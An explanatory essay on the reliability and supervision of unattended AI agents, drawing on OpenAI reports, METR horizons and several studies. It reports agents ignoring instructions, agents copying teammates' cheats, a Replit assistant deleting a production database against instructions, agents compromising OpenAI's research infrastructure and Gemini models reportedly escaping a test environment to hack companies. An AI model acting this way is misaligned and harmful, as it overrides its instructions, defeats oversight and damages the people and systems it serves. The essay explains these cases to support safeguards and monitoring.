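OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The September report contains evidence of such a shift, as agents' token use grew notably between January and August for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two types of work at which they later had the highest success rates. But researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which could have lowered the success rate. To separate these effects, OpenAI could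 calculate the March and October rates for the same mix of work.

### Are real time horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that METR's charts greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. Naam uses OpenAI's figures and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

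Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Naam compares these results with benchmark-based estimates that are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

The short 80% horizon is plausible. As a rough check, we can draw METR's curve through OpenAI's two published success rates, treating the tasks in each group as if they all took 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the geometric middle of the range:

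| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This method gives about the same 80% horizon for October as Naam's, even though it doesn't adjust for bad requests. But it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, and if it were 36%, the horizon would be 13 minutes. The 50% horizon would barely change in either case.

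Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted. In the rough calculation, the 80% horizon grew just as slowly between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. So whether real work lags behind the forecasts depends partly on which success rate one uses.

The difference between nine and 16 minutes is also weak evidence that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. If the same is true of company tasks, a small difference in success rate could produce a large difference in the horizon.

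OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so a 16-minute horizon does not mean that agents are useless for longer work. An impossible request fails regardless of how long a person would have spent on it. A few such failures can greatly shorten the 80% horizon with little effect on the 50% horizon.

The 33-fold gap is harder to defend as a measure of how wrong METR's results are. Naam compares his figure for OpenAI with a time horizon of about nine hours, which METR didn't measure. It comes from a rule of thumb that converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into a time horizon. METR measured an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. That ratio may be too low, because METR might measure a longer horizon for the newer models that OpenAI used in October, but it doesn't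 depend on an extrapolation.

The two sets of human times may also reflect different levels of familiarity with the project. METR's times come from people who had never seen it, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task estimated at 16 minutes could take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours. A factor of ten, the upper end of the range, would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold, but a factor of four would leave it at about eightfold. ErnestScribbler's estimated factor of 2.3 for unusually fast or slow testers is also too small to explain the whole gap.

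Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. They may also save their most awkward problems for agents because a failed attempt takes little of their time. Either habit would lower the success rate on tasks of a given length. But researchers could also delegate only what the agent is likely to do well, which would raise the rate. OpenAI's published figures don't show which effect is larger.

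Naam's practical warning is better supported than the exact ratio. A company deciding what to leave to an unsupervised agent should rely on its own success rate with agents on that type of work, not on METR's 50% horizon.

### When people judge the whole result

Some of the gap may come from stricter judgement. In METR's tests, agents did much worse when METR judged the whole result. A program can pass every test and still be unusable because its documentation is wrong or it solves a different problem from the one its user had in mind. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

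A more demanding example comes from *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about experiments led by a team at Princeton. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. It gave each question to an agent with computing resources, thousands of dollars for model use and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

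The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers. But they dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, after testing them on poor or artificial data. They made no fundamental changes to their approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of the model budget spent.

An AI review tool identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their findings. Just adding another reviewer to the harness might not have helped, because the agents failed to act on the reviews they already had.

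Two runs are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the team spent more than a hundred hours analyzing the logs and found specific reasons for the failures, which don't depend on the reviewers' taste.

### Do agents drift from their instructions?

The agents in the Princeton experiments also ignored explicit instructions on how much time to spend exploring, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be. This is a serious problem in unattended work, because nobody is there to repeat the instructions.

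An agent drifts when it follows an instruction at first and gradually stops. An agent that breaks a rule late in a long run may instead never have followed it. Sobal and colleagues suspected drift in StaminaBench, where agents broke written rules as the requests accumulated, but the later requests also applied to larger programs, which could also explain the failures. We therefore have examples of agents ignoring instructions in long runs, but little direct evidence of drift.

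A tester could check for drift by recording at regular intervals whether the agent follows each rule, and by running the same kind of step early in some runs and late in others. A harness can enforce many rules itself, for example by rejecting a paper that exceeds the page limit or automatically starting a review every six hours.

### Two agents with the same success rate

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on the same task, whether it can tell when it has failed, or how much damage its failures cause. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately. They define the consistency of results as

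$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. The consistency is 1 for an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and 0 for one that solves every task half the time, although both have a success rate of 50%.

Predictability depends on the agent's stated confidence. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time. The agent is calibrated, meaning its confidence is accurate on average. But its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check, because right and wrong answers have the same rating. That requires discrimination, meaning the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

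Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on GAIA's general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service, running every task five times. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The models became better calibrated, but on GAIA they barely improved at telling right answers from wrong ones, and some of the newest models got worse at it. Many models also remained sensitive to the wording of a request, even when the meaning stayed the same.

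These tests did not include coding runs of several hours, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each benchmark. Coding results may be more consistent, since a model's runs on the same METR task usually ended the same way. So we shouldn't assume the consistency results hold for coding agents, but the reasons for measuring consistency still apply.

For severity, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance that an agent breaks a safety rule by the average harm when it does:

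$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity}$$

The safety score counts a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. But if the high-severity violation is deleting a company's customer records, it could easily be thousands of times worse than a low-severity one. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide rare disasters, so they keep safety out of their overall reliability score. A company should also list the specific failures it can't accept and test for each one.

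### Checks that nobody makes

Projects that use many agents have another weakness. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided each project into eight parts, one for each programmer.

In one project, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two targets that could not both be met: catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. A missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would already have brought the average cost to $1,445.

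Teams of agents tended to accept more missed patients than single agents did in order to save money. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents'. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second project, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at three points. So a good result from a single agent, or from a team on another project, doesn't reliably predict what a team will do.

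The researchers looked for diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. An AI model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis project.

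That figure may overstate the causal effect. The model that read the logs had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its findings, though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news project, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The experiments with remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how the teams worked. Reviewing each programmer's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety, and a group chat helped only in some cases. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file.

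The study tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may behave differently. It also didn't test long runs. A similar problem could arise when a harness gives one feature at a time to a series of fresh agents, since each may act as if another session had checked the whole program. Nobody has tested this directly, but a simple safeguard is to make testing the complete program a separate task, with one agent responsible for it.

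Vaid also found that agents copied their teammates' cheats. A team therefore still needs a grader that it can't change, even if one agent has authority over safety.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the September report, OpenAI shut down the service on 20 July that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

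Some of the paused research resumed under stronger controls, while other work remained on hold. On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions for its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model may therefore move risky work to another unless the same safeguards apply to both.

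OpenAI's September report doesn't say how long the agents had been running, or that run length contributed to the incident, so we can't tell whether a shorter time limit would have prevented it. A long run gives an agent more opportunities to misuse its access, but an agent with too much access could cause harm within minutes.

OpenAI's case may not be unique. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies.

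### Supervising an unattended run

Even people who want to supervise their agents closely may not have the time. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person each day in October, which is about 46 hours of work. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing it would have less than three minutes for each hour of work.

People therefore have to choose what to review. An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide if it doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. The damage a mistake could cause is a better guide. A draft chart may need no review before someone uses it, but a change to a payment system should be reviewed even if the agent is almost always right.

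Checkpoints limit how much work a mistake can waste. If an agent is equally likely to go wrong at any point in an eight-hour run, reviewing only at the end would waste four hours of work on average. Reviewing every two hours would cut the average loss to one hour, if the reviewer catches the mistake at the next check. At each checkpoint, the harness should give the reviewer the latest test results and a short account of what has changed and what the agent has ruled out.

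Human review may be most useful early in a run. The Princeton agents gave up their most ambitious aims on the first day, so a researcher who reviewed that decision then would have had five days left to change it. A review on the last day could still have corrected the paper's length, but it would have come too late to change the paper's direction.

**Reversible actions** make it safer to let an agent continue between checks. An agent can edit a separate copy of the code, and the harness can move files to a temporary folder instead of deleting them. Before the agent changes a database, the harness can back it up and confirm that the backup works. Some actions, such as sending an email or publishing private data, can't be reliably undone. The agent should prepare these and wait for approval, continuing with other work if it can.

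**Limited permissions** protect against an agent that doesn't follow its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A clearer instruction might have helped, but without permission to delete the database, the agent could not have deleted it directly. For most coding jobs, an agent needs access only to its own copy of the project, test data and a short list of websites. It rarely needs passwords for live systems.

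Permissions also need active monitoring, because an agent may find a flaw in them. Google monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that goes beyond what the user intended, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. The Ukrainian article *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

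**Human review** works best as the last of several checks. Google's agents are translating large programs into Rust, including an operating-system kernel with more than 800,000 lines of code. Nobody could review that much code well in the few minutes that OpenAI's researchers have for each hour of agent work. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google combines automatic and manual audits with tests in a simulated environment before deploying the new code.

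Review also can't make up for a very low success rate. Suppose a reviewer accepts all the good work and catches 80% of the failures. If agents succeed on 46 of 100 tasks, the reviewer will accept about 11 of the 54 failures, so nearly one in five accepted results will be faulty. If they succeed on 79, the reviewer will accept about four failures, or about one in 20 accepted results.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more independently it works. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful to someone who checks its work, but may be unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. In one internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. That is good evidence that the agents help experts who can correct them, but it doesn't show that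 the agents could do the same work without those experts.
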